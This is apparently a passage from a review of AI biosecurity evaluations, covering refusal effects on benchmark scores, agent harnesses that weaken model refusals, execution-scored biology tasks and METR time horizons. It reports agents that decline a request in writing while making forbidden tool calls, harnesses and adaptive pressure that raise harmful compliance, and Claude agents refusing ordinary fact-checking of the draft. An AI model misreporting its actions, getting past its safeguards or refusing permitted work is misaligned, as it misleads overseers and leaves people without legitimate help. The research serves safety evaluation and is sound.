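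In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Stephen Turner (2026), a data scientist who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, reviews what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. Chan and colleagues likewise warn that accuracy on written or computer-based tasks may not predict performance in a wet lab. They add that developers can raise a score by training towards the test without improving the ability behind it.

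Li and colleagues made a more limited claim for WMDP from the start. They wrote that a low score probably means a model lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean it is unsafe, because it may be unable to combine facts into the required sequence of steps. Ho and Berg likewise concluded that poor scores on biology benchmarks in general are a good sign but strong scores are hard to interpret.

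### When a low score is a refusal

A low score is reassuring only if the model tried to answer the questions. On a multiple-choice test, a refusal normally counts as a wrong answer. Suppose two models each score 30 on a 100-question test, but one answers every question while the other refuses 60 and gets 30 of the remaining 40 right. The second model clearly knows more, although the scores are identical.

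In SecureBio's tests, Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the questions on molecular biology methods and more than 90 per cent of those on dangerous human pathogens. On the questions it answered, it scored higher than GPT-5.5, which refused almost none. Counting every refusal as an error would have made Opus 4 look far less knowledgeable than it was.

SecureBio therefore also reports scores that leave out the refused questions, but this correction can mislead as well. A model does not refuse at random, and if the questions it refuses are also the hardest ones, its corrected score will be too high. The pathogen result for Opus 4 is based on less than a tenth of the test, so it is weak evidence for ranking the model above others.

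How much refusals affect a score depends on the test. On WMDP, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* found refusals from only one of its four models, gpt-oss-120b, which declined 0.6 per cent of the biology questions and 1.7 per cent of the chemistry ones, few enough to hardly affect a score. Refusals are a bigger problem on practical questions about pathogens, which are also the questions most closely connected to misuse.

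Results also depend on how a test is set up. OpenAI switched off its biological content filter for SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5, so an ordinary user asking the same questions might have got fewer answers. Refusal rates can also change after a model's release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks models' responses over time to a fixed set of 542 hazardous and benign prompts. In early November 2026, the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 per cent. On a knowledge test, such a change could be mistaken for a sudden gain in knowledge.

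While working on the review, Turner gave a group of Claude agents the draft and its sources and asked them to check every fact. This worked for a while, but then nearly every model he tried refused because of the subject matter, and he finished the checking by hand. A grader who saw only that the output was missing could not have told whether the models were unwilling or unable to do the work.

Unlearning is meant to avoid the problem by removing the knowledge itself, so that no one can recover it by getting past the model's refusal. But Chan and colleagues caution that a lower WMDP score after unlearning does not prove that the dangerous ability is completely or reliably gone.

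### The same biology, with and without code

All of these tests end once the model answers. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, Cai (2025) calls the VCT "pretty limited" because it measures only single-turn conversations. SecureBio has also built ABC-Bench, which tests whether agents can carry out biology tasks with software. But a failing score on that kind of test doesn't by itself show whether the agent lacked the biology knowledge or could not get its code to run.

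*Same Biology, Different Scores*, a paper from ICML 2026, tries to separate the two. It introduces DISSECT, a set of nine agentic biosecurity tasks that includes matched pairs. Both tasks in a pair have the same scientific content, but only one requires the model to write and run code. In a harmless pair based on the laundry enzyme from earlier, one version might have the model read a short description of several variants and say which should work best in cold water. In the other, it would have to extract the same facts from data files with a script before choosing. If a model did well on the first and badly on the second, the likely cause would be difficulty with coding rather than with chemistry.

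Some of the leading models tested scored close to the maximum without code but almost the minimum when they had to run it. The better model on one version of a test could also be the worse one on the other. Having code tools sometimes made performance worse on tasks that depended mainly on reasoning.

The simplest form of item response theory does not handle these ranking flips well, because it gives each model a single ability, θ. If one model is better at biology in words and another at biology through code, no single number can rank them correctly on both. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook treats the model and its harness together as the test-taker in an agentic benchmark, so the estimated ability belongs partly to the harness. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology*, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 16 of 63 attempts in one harness and 13 in another. The weights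 were the same in both, so the difference may come from the harness, but a gap of three could also be chance.

For anyone assessing risk, the reason a model fails matters as much as the failure. If a model knows the biology but cannot run the code, performance might improve quickly with a better harness or a successor that is better at programming, whereas a model that lacks the biology would need different training. A failed agentic test could therefore give false comfort, just as a high score on a question set could cause undue alarm. In RAND's study of tool selection, agents similarly could often name the right biological tool but seldom run it consistently.

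DISSECT also found that some models refused a task when a tool interface was present but answered it when the tools were removed. This complicates the main result, because part of a drop in score could come from refusals rather than from trouble with code.

DISSECT has only two matched pairs, one on molecular biology and one on biosecurity reasoning, so an oddity in one task could explain much of the result in either field. The paper calls its evidence preliminary. The evidence is enough to show that the two abilities can diverge, but not how often they do or how large the gap usually is.

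More pairs would help, and so would a third version of each task. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) points out that removing a tool takes away both its actions and the information it provides. In experiments with agents that query databases, the two effects sometimes cancelled out, so a useful source of information seemed to make no difference. The study separated them by adding a read-only substitute that gave the agent the same information. In a DISSECT pair, a third version that supplied the code's output instead of asking the model to write the code would show whether a model had failed at programming or at interpreting the results.

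## Why a model's refusals may not hold inside an agent

Anyone who builds an agent on a model that refuses dangerous requests in chat is relying on the model to refuse them inside the agent too. Most research on the question has found that models refuse less often inside an agent, although in DISSECT some models refused a task only when a tool interface was present.

### The same model with and without a harness

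*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested whether a model's refusals hold inside scientific agents by keeping the model fixed and changing only what surrounded it. Four OpenAI models received 50 requests from an existing benchmark, all openly asking for ways to make a chemical compound more harmful. Each model received the requests on its own and inside each of five harnesses. CACTUS and ChemToolAgent connect a model to chemistry software, STELLA and Biomni cover biomedical research more broadly, and DrugAgent uses several cooperating agents to automate programming for drug discovery.

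Their measure is a subtraction:

change = harmful-compliance rate with the harness − harmful-compliance rate without it

If a model complies with 2 per cent of harmful requests on its own and 20 per cent inside a harness, the increase is 18 percentage points. Subtracting the model's own rate avoids attributing to the harness a weakness the model already had.

The table gives the rates for direct requests, which the researchers submitted without rewording or disguise. A request counts toward the rate if at least one of three answers to it was harmful.

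| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harness | 2% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| Biomni | 24% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| STELLA | 2% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 50% | 28% | 4% |

Each request accounts for two percentage points, so the small changes with CACTUS amount to one or two requests and could be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for DrugAgent, where GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 36 requests, compared with one on its own. STELLA did not raise the rate of harmful answers for any model, and no harness raised it for GPT-6-Luna. The increases were often larger under adaptive pressure. Depending on the harness, the rate rose from 2 per cent to between 38 and 60 per cent for GPT-5.5, and from 2 per cent to between 8 and 30 per cent for GPT-6-Luna.

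GPT-6-Luna's results on direct requests are less reassuring than they look. The model explicitly refused only 46 per cent of the time on its own and 9 per cent inside DrugAgent. Most of its answers inside DrugAgent were neither clear refusals nor, according to the judges, harmful. Lee and colleagues could not tell from the totals what these answers contained, but they could have been incomplete or technically wrong. The researchers doubt that technical errors will remain a safeguard as models improve.

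The refusal figures are rougher than the harmfulness figures because they come from a program that looks for keywords. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models in several harnesses and found that scoring refusals by keyword instead of with an AI judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of five findings.

### Three chances to comply

Counting a request as harmful compliance if any of three answers is harmful gives higher rates than scoring a single answer would. Suppose a model has an 8 per cent chance of giving a harmful answer each time it receives a request. The chance that all three answers are harmless is 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92, or about 78 per cent, so the request has about a 22 per cent chance of counting as harmful compliance, even though the model's behaviour has not changed.

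This calculation assumes that the three answers are independent and that every request is equally likely to get a harmful answer. If the model always complied with the same 8 per cent of requests and never with the others, the rate would stay at 8 per cent however many times the researchers asked.

The actual results lie between these extremes. Inside Biomni, 16 per cent of GPT-5.2's individual answers were harmful. If the three tries at each request were independent, 41 per cent of requests would have produced at least one harmful answer, but only 24 per cent did. For DrugAgent, 50 per cent of individual answers were harmful, and the share of requests was 72 per cent rather than the 88 per cent expected under independence. Harmful answers were evidently concentrated on certain requests.

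The three-answer rule is a reasonable choice for assessing the threat from someone determined to misuse an agent, because they can ask three times. The average over single answers is a better guide to what happens when someone asks once. DrugAgent looks bad on both measures, with a rise for GPT-5.2 of 70 points under the three-answer rule and 49 points under the average. When differences are smaller, the choice of measure can decide the result. On one reworded version of the requests, GPT-5.6-Luna did 4 points worse inside STELLA than on its own under the three-answer rule, but 4 points better on average.

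### How far the chemistry result reaches

All four models come from OpenAI, so the study cannot show whether models from other developers also stop refusing in the same harnesses. The requests cover only one kind of chemistry problem. Results might differ for biology, or for a long project whose harmful purpose emerges only gradually.

The judging is a bigger concern. GPT-5.5 served as all three judges and was also one of the models tested. No chemists checked whether the answers would work. Like the AI grader in the ChemCrow comparison, a judge looking for harm could mistake confident, detailed but wrong chemistry for real help.

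On 50 very hard science questions from a benchmark called GPQA, GPT-5.2 got 62 per cent right on its own and only 28 per cent inside DrugAgent, so many of the harmful answers it gave there may also have been wrong. The 72 per cent figure is therefore a better measure of willingness to answer harmful requests than of how dangerous the answers were.

ChemToolAgent is more worrying because it increased GPT-5.2's harmful compliance as well as raising its score on the science questions to 68 per cent. STELLA raised the science score further, to 76 per cent, without increasing harmful compliance on direct requests. A harness can therefore make a model better at science questions without making it more likely to answer harmful ones.

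### Biomni in a second study

*BioVeil MATRIX* (Provatas, Self and colleagues, 2026), a study of biological agents, also includes Biomni. The study had one experiment on capability and another on refusals, but only the capability experiment kept the model fixed. In that experiment, the language model Biomni-R0 correctly answered 74.6 per cent of the WMDP benchmark's biology and chemistry questions on its own, and 78.5 per cent inside Biomni's agent software.

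That gain of about four points, which measures accuracy rather than refusal, is the net result of larger changes in both directions. The agent correctly answered nearly half of the questions that the model alone had got wrong, or about 12 per cent of the whole set. For the net gain to be only four points, it must also have got wrong some questions that the model alone had got right, amounting to about 8 per cent of the set. The agent could search the web, so it may have looked up some of the answers it gained.

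In the refusal experiment, Provatas and colleagues tested Biomni, another agent called K-Dense Analyst, and three chat models on prompts from ten categories of possible misuse. They gave each response 0 for a refusal, 1 for general educational discussion, 2 for breaking the task into abstract steps, or 3 for help that resembled a usable workflow. Both agents scored 2 or 3 on every prompt, while the chat models refused 23 times out of 30.

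The paper presents this as evidence that agents assist with tasks that the safeguards of their base models would block. The experiment cannot establish that, because the researchers used the public websites and did not run the same models with and without the agents. Refusals also varied widely between the chat models themselves. ChatGPT 5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each refused nine of the ten prompts, while Grok 4.1 refused five. The researchers had also drafted the prompts with help from Biomni, K-Dense and Grok, the three systems that refused least, which may have tilted the wording towards requests those systems would answer.

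The chemistry study is better evidence of Biomni's effect on refusals, and it found a smaller effect. On direct requests, Biomni raised harmful compliance by 22 points for GPT-5.2 and 10 points for GPT-5.5, but not at all for the two newer models.

The matrix that gives the paper its name is a catalogue of how AI might assist biological misuse, modelled on the catalogues of attack methods that computer-security teams use. It lists 22 techniques in ten categories, which run from gathering information to what happens after an attack. Evaluators can use it to check which stages their tests leave out, but it does not estimate how likely each stage is.

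### Refusing in words and acting anyway

An agent can make a tool call that it should have refused, then decline the request in its final message. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) built a benchmark to count such cases. They gave six leading models mock tools in six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals and finance, and used fixed rules to check every tool call. In one pharmaceutical case, a model replied that it had to follow data-protection rules while calling tools to retrieve and export restricted data.

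Even when the instructions reminded models to check that an action was authorised, such cases occurred in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs, or about 5 per cent. The rate was much higher for some combinations of model and instructions. When the instructions encouraged GPT-5.2 to use its tools, it refused in writing in 266 runs, but in 211 of those it had also attempted a forbidden call. A test that checked only the final message would have recorded all 211 as refusals.

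Some of these models may have looked up sensitive data and then declined to share it. Cartagena and Teixeira argue that the tool call is already a violation, because a real system would run the query as soon as the model made it. This is convincing for actions that nobody can undo, but less so for a lookup whose results are never shared. The mock tools also had no logins or other barriers, so the benchmark counts attempts that a real system might have blocked.

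Models are hard to compare on this benchmark because some avoid tools altogether. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80 per cent of runs, while the other five models did so in 21 to 33 per cent. But Claude used no tools in 74 per cent of its runs. In runs with at least one tool call, the six models stayed within the rules only 11 to 24 per cent of the time.

*Behavior Beyond Text*, a follow-up by Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), looked only at requests that a model had already refused in chat. When five models with downloadable weights had tools, between 10 and 52 per cent of these requests led to an unsafe tool call, depending on the model. The rate was highest for Qwen3-14B, which had refused about three-quarters of the harmful requests in chat, almost the best refusal rate of the five. The versions of the requests used with tools also named specific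 tools, so some of the effect may come from the wording.

### Possible causes

Nobody has yet shown which part of a scientific harness weakens refusals, which is one reason Lee and colleagues want developers to retest an agent after every change to its harness. Under adaptive pressure, they switched off STELLA's memory or external tools, and Biomni's tools. The harmful-compliance rate moved by six points at most, while the full harnesses were 26 to 54 points above the models alone. They do not rule out any of these parts as a cause, since removing one can disrupt the others. The explanations below are hypotheses, and most of the evidence for them comes from agents that do not do science.

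A harness's instructions may push the model towards completing the task. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that none of their system prompts, the standing instructions to the model, explicitly mentioned refusing harmful requests. The wording of instructions can make a difference. In the GAP benchmark, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73 per cent of runs with the reminder about authorisation, 31 per cent with neutral instructions and 16 per cent with encouragement to use tools.

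Agent-style instructions may affect refusals mainly when the model has tools to use. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, moved eight open-weight models from chat to tool use in stages. Agent-style instructions without tools had little consistent effect. Refusals fell in all eight models once tools were visible, even though the researchers asked for an answer in ordinary prose, and fell further when they told the models to act. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate was 94 per cent in chat, 96 per cent with agent-style instructions, 40 per cent with visible tools and 10 per cent with the instruction to act.

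Rodríguez and colleagues could still distinguish harmful from benign requests by examining the models' internal activity, so the models do not seem to have lost the information that a request was harmful. But with tools present, the models refused only when the internal signal of harm was stronger than without them. The comparison between chat and tool use is imperfect because an AI judge scored the chat answers while a program checked for tool calls. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could, so reasoning models may behave differently.

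Provatas and colleagues favour task splitting as the explanation, in which a planner might turn a request that the model would refuse into several smaller ones that each look acceptable. Provatas and colleagues did not test this, and it fits the chemistry results only loosely, since a short question about one compound leaves little to split. Gringras tested a harness that divides tasks among several model calls. It lowered safety scores by 7.3 points on average, while two other designs each lowered them by less than one point. But most of those tests were multiple-choice questions about bias, truthfulness and flattery, and the splitting often removed the answer options. Restoring the options recovered 40 to 91 per cent of the loss for four of five models. Splitting improved the score on the one benchmark that measured refusals.

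Repeated calls could also make a harmful answer more likely, because each call is another chance for the model to comply. But simple repetition can't explain much of DrugAgent's result. On its own, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer about 1.3 per cent of the time. If every call were an independent try at that rate, DrugAgent would need more than 50 calls per request to produce harmful answers 50 per cent of the time, which seems a lot for a short chemistry question. If repetition matters, it is probably because later calls differ from the original request.

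Inside an agent, a model has more context when it decides whether to refuse, such as tool descriptions, earlier steps and search results. This context may make a harmful request less prominent, or make the next step look like a continuation of work already under way. In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added the parts of a web-browsing agent to GPT-4o one at a time and tested each version on ten harmful requests, three times each. GPT-4o clearly refused all 30 times on its own, and 28 times when the system prompt included the user's goal. This fell to 22 when it also had to choose its actions step by step, and to 16 when it could also see its earlier actions and the web pages. The decline suggests that several parts contribute, but the size of each drop is very uncertain, given only 30 runs per version and a model from 2024.

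Some agents may also have no obvious way to refuse, because the harness expects a tool call at every turn. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5, running as plain tool-calling agents, never refused the harmful tasks in the AgentHarm benchmark. After the researchers added a safety-checking step and made refusal an available action, both models refused more than 90 per cent of these tasks without any retraining. The few tasks they still accepted were more harmful on average than those they had accepted before, probably because the models had not recognised them as harmful.

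## What tests scored by execution have found

Tests scored by execution measure whether a model that agrees to help can also do the work. They check the script, file or conclusion that an agent produces, usually with a program. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three such tasks. The first was to design DNA fragments that a company could make and a laboratory could join into a longer sequence. The second was to write a script for a laboratory robot. The third was a dual-use sequence-design task, whose prompt the researchers withheld for safety reasons.

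### From prompt to score

In the robot task, the agent must write a Python script that makes a low-cost liquid-handling robot carry out a routine method for joining pieces of DNA. The prompt describes the robot's equipment and lists which liquids are in which wells, but the agent must calculate how much of each liquid to transfer. The agent can open a file containing the laboratory kit's instruction manual.

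The agent has a command line, a Python interpreter, web search and the robot manufacturer's simulator, which runs a script without a robot and reports errors. The instructions tell the agent to test its script in the simulator and correct any errors before submitting it, so it gets the kind of feedback that made retries so useful in the ten-step example. A grading program then checks whether the submitted script runs, loads the right equipment, uses the right volumes, makes the right transfers and incubates the mixture correctly. Each criterion is worth part of a total score of 1, and the agent's explanation does not count towards it.

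Small details of the environment can change what a test like this measures. During development, agents kept looking for the kit manual online, but their web tool could not retrieve it. Human participants could read it online, so Liu and colleagues put a copy in the agents' environment. Without that copy, the score would have partly reflected the web tool's failure to retrieve the manual.

All the scores below come from checks on a computer, though scripts from an older OpenAI model also worked on a physical robot.

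### Seven principles

Liu and colleagues set out seven principles for agentic biosecurity benchmarks. A benchmark should measure abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, while revealing as little hazardous information as possible. It should test models as agents with tools. Its tasks should cover a range of abilities. They are most informative when they match successive steps on one route to harm, because evaluators can then estimate whether a model could complete the whole route. Scoring should be objective and reproducible, preferably by a program that checks what the agent made. The test should be quick enough to run on many models. Finally, evaluators should give the same work to people and report exactly who they were and what they had to do.

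Some of these principles conflict. Automatic scoring needs answers that a program can check, which favours tasks an agent can finish by writing code. Liu and colleagues consider this the most important limit on what ABC-Bench covers. Withholding a prompt reduces the hazard but makes the result harder for outsiders to check. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* calls the three tasks "a narrow slice" of the capabilities an attacker would need, and adds that the findings do not show that AI has definitively lowered the threshold for developing a bioweapon.

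### Eight models against the experts

Each model attempted each task ten times. The human experts were biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of relevant laboratory work and at least two years of Python experience. They had up to five hours per task, earned $200 for each task they finished and could not use AI. They worked 175 hours in total. Their mean scores were 0.33 on fragment design (12 people), 0.22 on the dual-use task (13 people) and 0.20 on the robot script (nine people).

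Liu and colleagues report that every model they tested beat the median expert on all three tasks, excluding cases where a model refused. On the robot script, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored a perfect 1 in all ten runs. The lowest-scoring model, Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 0.51 and still did better than about nine in ten of the experts.

The median expert score is very easy to beat. On fragment design, the published mean, margin of error and percentiles fit a group in which seven of the 12 experts scored zero, four scored about 0.75 and one got full marks. The median expert in that group would have scored zero, so a model that earned any credit at all would do better. The figures for the dual-use task also imply that more than half of the experts scored close to zero. Comparing the models with the experts who succeeded is more informative. On fragment design, Kimi K2.5 averaged 0.75,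 about the same as the group of four, and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.96, higher than every expert except the one with full marks.

So many near-zero scores from qualified biologists suggest that something about the test lowered their results. Liu and colleagues point to the coding requirement. Biologists normally design DNA fragments with a dedicated program or by hand, but the test required a Python script, and several experts made programming errors. The researchers also suspect that feedback after the first task would have helped the experts spend their time better on the next. However, the experts also had more hints, because they worked from an earlier version of the prompts. The results are good evidence that agents beat most biologists at this work when it is set as a programming problem, but weaker evidence that they beat biologists who can use their usual tools.

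The models did worst on the dual-use task, which has no published protocol. The four that attempted it without substantial refusals averaged between 0.39 and 0.78 on it, and between 0.75 and 0.96 on fragment design. Liu and colleagues conclude that models apply documented methods at an expert level but are weaker at conceptual leaps. That is plausible, but the tasks have different marking criteria, so the lower scores could also reflect stricter marking. SecureBio suggests that the dual-use task may be the most relevant to biosecurity, because it depends less on coding and the experts were most competitive on it.

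### What refusals do to the scores

ABC-Bench leaves refused attempts out of its averages. The table shows the effect on fragment design scores. The last column is each model's score multiplied by the share of attempts it did not refuse, which is roughly what it would have scored if refusals had counted as zero.

| | Score without refusals | Share refused | Score with refusals as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
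| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0% | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71 | 52% | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 | 50% | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 58% | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 28% | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0% | 0.76 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 1% | 0.74 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks as either the best model in the table or one of the worst, depending on whether the score is corrected for refusals. The corrected score is a better guide to what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals, while the uncorrected score is closer to what an ordinary user would get.

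No correction can help when a model refuses every sample, as Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did on the dual-use task. Claude Opus 4 refused 90 per cent. The researchers had worded the prompt to conceal its purpose, but these models recognised it anyway. The older Claude Sonnet 4 refused nothing. The high refusal rates are encouraging for refusals inside an agent, but they mean the test cannot measure what three of the most recent models can do on its most sensitive task. If newer models keep refusing more, outside evaluators will know least about the most important models, unless developers give them access to versions with the safeguards switched off.

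### Choosing a tool and running it

The agents in ABC-Bench had general software such as Python. RAND's test of seven agents, published by Lee and colleagues in June 2026, covered specialised biological design tools instead.

The part about choosing tools was a knowledge test, although the agents could search the web. It had 61 questions, each in an open-ended version and a multiple-choice version with 53 tools as options. Many scores fell from around 80 per cent on the other questions to between about 30 and 70 on those that described a research scenario. But Lee and colleagues wrote the two sets separately, so the scenario questions may just have been harder.

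Agents were tested on running the tools by execution, with ten attempts at each version of a task. In one case study, they had to reproduce calculations from a published paper after the researchers had removed the results from the paper and its code. The final number had to match to within 0.01. In the other, agents used a protein-design model to redesign a protein, which in one version was the harmless green fluorescent protein. A program checked six things, including whether the agent had used the model's prediction functions and whether the new protein had a suitable length. None of the checks established whether the protein would work, and nobody made it, so full marks meant only that the agent had operated the tool sensibly.

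Many of the failures each came from a single mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 often submitted a protein of the wrong length because it had overlooked gaps in a data file. Grok 4.3 frequently concluded, despite instructions to the contrary, that the design model could not run without a graphics processor, and wrote a substitute demonstration without it. Lee and colleagues think that an attentive user could have corrected many such mistakes with a follow-up question, even without knowing the tool. If so, a test of fully autonomous agents understates what a person and an agent could do together.

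Models with downloadable weights did about as well as the others on the green fluorescent protein task, possibly because it was too easy to separate them. On the task involving a viral protein, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly refused or ran into a content filter, so two of the strongest models again had few scores to compare.

### From steps to a whole project

As in the ten-step example, a model can score well on individual steps and still be unlikely to finish a project. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) divided a dual-use protein-design project into a planning task and eight steps, and tested 15 models ten times on each. An AI model graded the plans, and programs graded everything else. Seven models refused every task. Only Gemini 3 Pro got full marks at least once on every step.

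Gemini 3 Pro got full marks every time on four of the steps, and 60, 50, 30 and 30 per cent of the time on the others. The average is 71 per cent. Cai and colleagues suggest multiplying the rates to estimate success on the whole project:

1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

A model that succeeds at 71 per cent of steps would complete the project about 2.7 per cent of the time. With partial credit, Claude Sonnet 4 had an average score of 0.81, compared with 0.82 for that model. But there was one step on which Claude Sonnet 4 never got full marks, so its estimated chance of completing the project is zero.

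Neither product is a reliable forecast. The researchers had already installed the design tools, and they gave the agents correct answers from earlier steps where they needed them, so an early mistake could not spoil later work. An agent working alone would have neither advantage. But a partly correct answer might be good enough to continue, and an agent with the whole project could go back and fix an earlier step. The rates are also rough, since each comes from ten runs. If Gemini 3 Pro's true rate on its two weakest steps were 50 per cent, the product would be 7.5 per cent.

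A low completion rate is only partly reassuring, because attempts are easy to repeat. At a rate of 2.7 per cent, 26 independent attempts would give about an even chance of at least one complete success, though the user would still need some way to tell which attempt had worked.

Human experts compared better with the models in ABLE, where eleven of them tried three of the tasks. They averaged 0.86 at running a design tool, the same as Claude Sonnet 4 and above Gemini 3 Pro's 0.76. The models did better at planning and interpreting results. Experts who had already used such tools averaged 0.94 at running one, which fits the suspicion that unfamiliar working methods held back the biologists in ABC-Bench.

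### Checking answers against existing experiments

A program can check whether a design meets a specification, but it usually takes an experiment to find out what the design does. In dual-use work, that experiment could be dangerous. Two recent benchmarks avoid new experiments by using measurements that laboratories have already made.

*DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to propose single changes to proteins in 30 dual-use scenarios, then compared the proposals with 187,695 existing measurements that the models could not see. The score is roughly the number of standard deviations by which a proposal exceeds the average measured change, in the direction that the scenario treats as riskier. The models scored 0.359 overall when they answered straight away and 0.475 after up to four rounds of revision with biological design tools.

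The tools may not account for all of that rise, because the models also had more chances to revise. Wang and colleagues ran a comparison with extra rounds and no tools, but the results were too noisy to separate the two effects. The share of proposals in the riskiest tenth of measured changes rose only slightly, from 21.4 to 23.5 per cent. Both figures are about twice what random choice would produce, so the models have some skill at finding these changes. But the measurements cover one change to one protein at a time, which is much simpler than altering a whole organism.

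The other benchmark, *BioSecBench-Function* by Wang, Xu and colleagues, has agents interpret experimental data rather than design anything. Its 111 tasks are built from published data on pathogens and toxins, and a program can check the answers. The researchers tested 22 combinations of model and harness. The best, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, got 50.3 per cent of its gradable attempts right, and the average was 37.6 per cent. These figures describe hard cases, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks of a kind that agents tend to fail.

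Some of the failures involved code that ran without errors. One task supplied output from a molecular simulation whose early readings were unreliable because the system had not yet settled. Agents that discarded those readings got the right answer, while agents that averaged over all the output got a wrong one. A test that checked only whether the analysis ran would have passed both groups.

The ranking also changed when Wang and colleagues counted refusals as failures. Claude Opus 5 fell to 42.3 per cent, and Grok 4.6, in a harness from its developer xAI, took first place with 44.1 per cent. With refusals excluded, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 100 per cent on one category in one harness and 58 per cent in another, because in the first harness it refused tasks that it attempted and failed in the second.

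### Computational research in human hours

Pass rates from different benchmarks are hard to compare because each depends on how difficult the tasks are. METR uses a more intuitive unit, the time a skilled person would need, and explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long an expert takes on each task, then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results, as in item response theory but with human time in place of difficulty. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50 per cent.

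*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A 27-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds half the time at tasks that take a human 27 hours, though the agent may finish much sooner. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now doubling about every 3.6 months.

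The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were systematically off by as much as individual people's times typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the latest figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

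The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, but that difficulty rises steadily with length above 30 minutes. Progressing from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller achievement than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

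Most of METR's tasks involve software and have answers that a program can check, and models do worse where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

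Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the benchmark trend greatly exaggerates what AI can do on real research. Naam's benchmark-based estimates of the time horizon at 80 per cent success are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated these estimates from Epoch AI's index, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. The direction of the gap is believable, since real projects have unclear goals and few automatic checks, but its size is much less certain. A scientific project that is mostly programming probably resembles METR's tasks fairly well, but one that depends on choosing the right question or on laboratory work does not.

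### How quickly these tests age

Execution tests can saturate just as question sets do, because the tasks stay the same even though the environment responds to what the agent does. Two models already have perfect scores on ABC-Bench's robot script task. Cai and colleagues expect evaluations built around particular design tools to go out of date quickly, and recommend testing more general abilities that carry over between tools.

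In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. By early March the set was nearly saturated again, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because too few tasks were hard enough for a precise estimate. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a new set whose longest tasks are four times the current horizon will last about seven months before horizons reach that length.

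Comparing harder replacements with human work also takes more expert time. Timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours, about 18 times the expert time that went into ABC-Bench.

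## From computer instructions to physical experiments

An agent's script can pass every check on a computer and still fail in a laboratory if a tube is empty or a sample has gone bad.

AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents plan and run experiments on DNA and RNA, shows how an agent's text leads to physical actions. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) describes an early demonstration in which a user asked in ordinary language for a test that makes samples fluoresce if they contain a particular genetic sequence. The system was to take a reading every five minutes and count any reading above 3,000 as positive.

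### From request to reading

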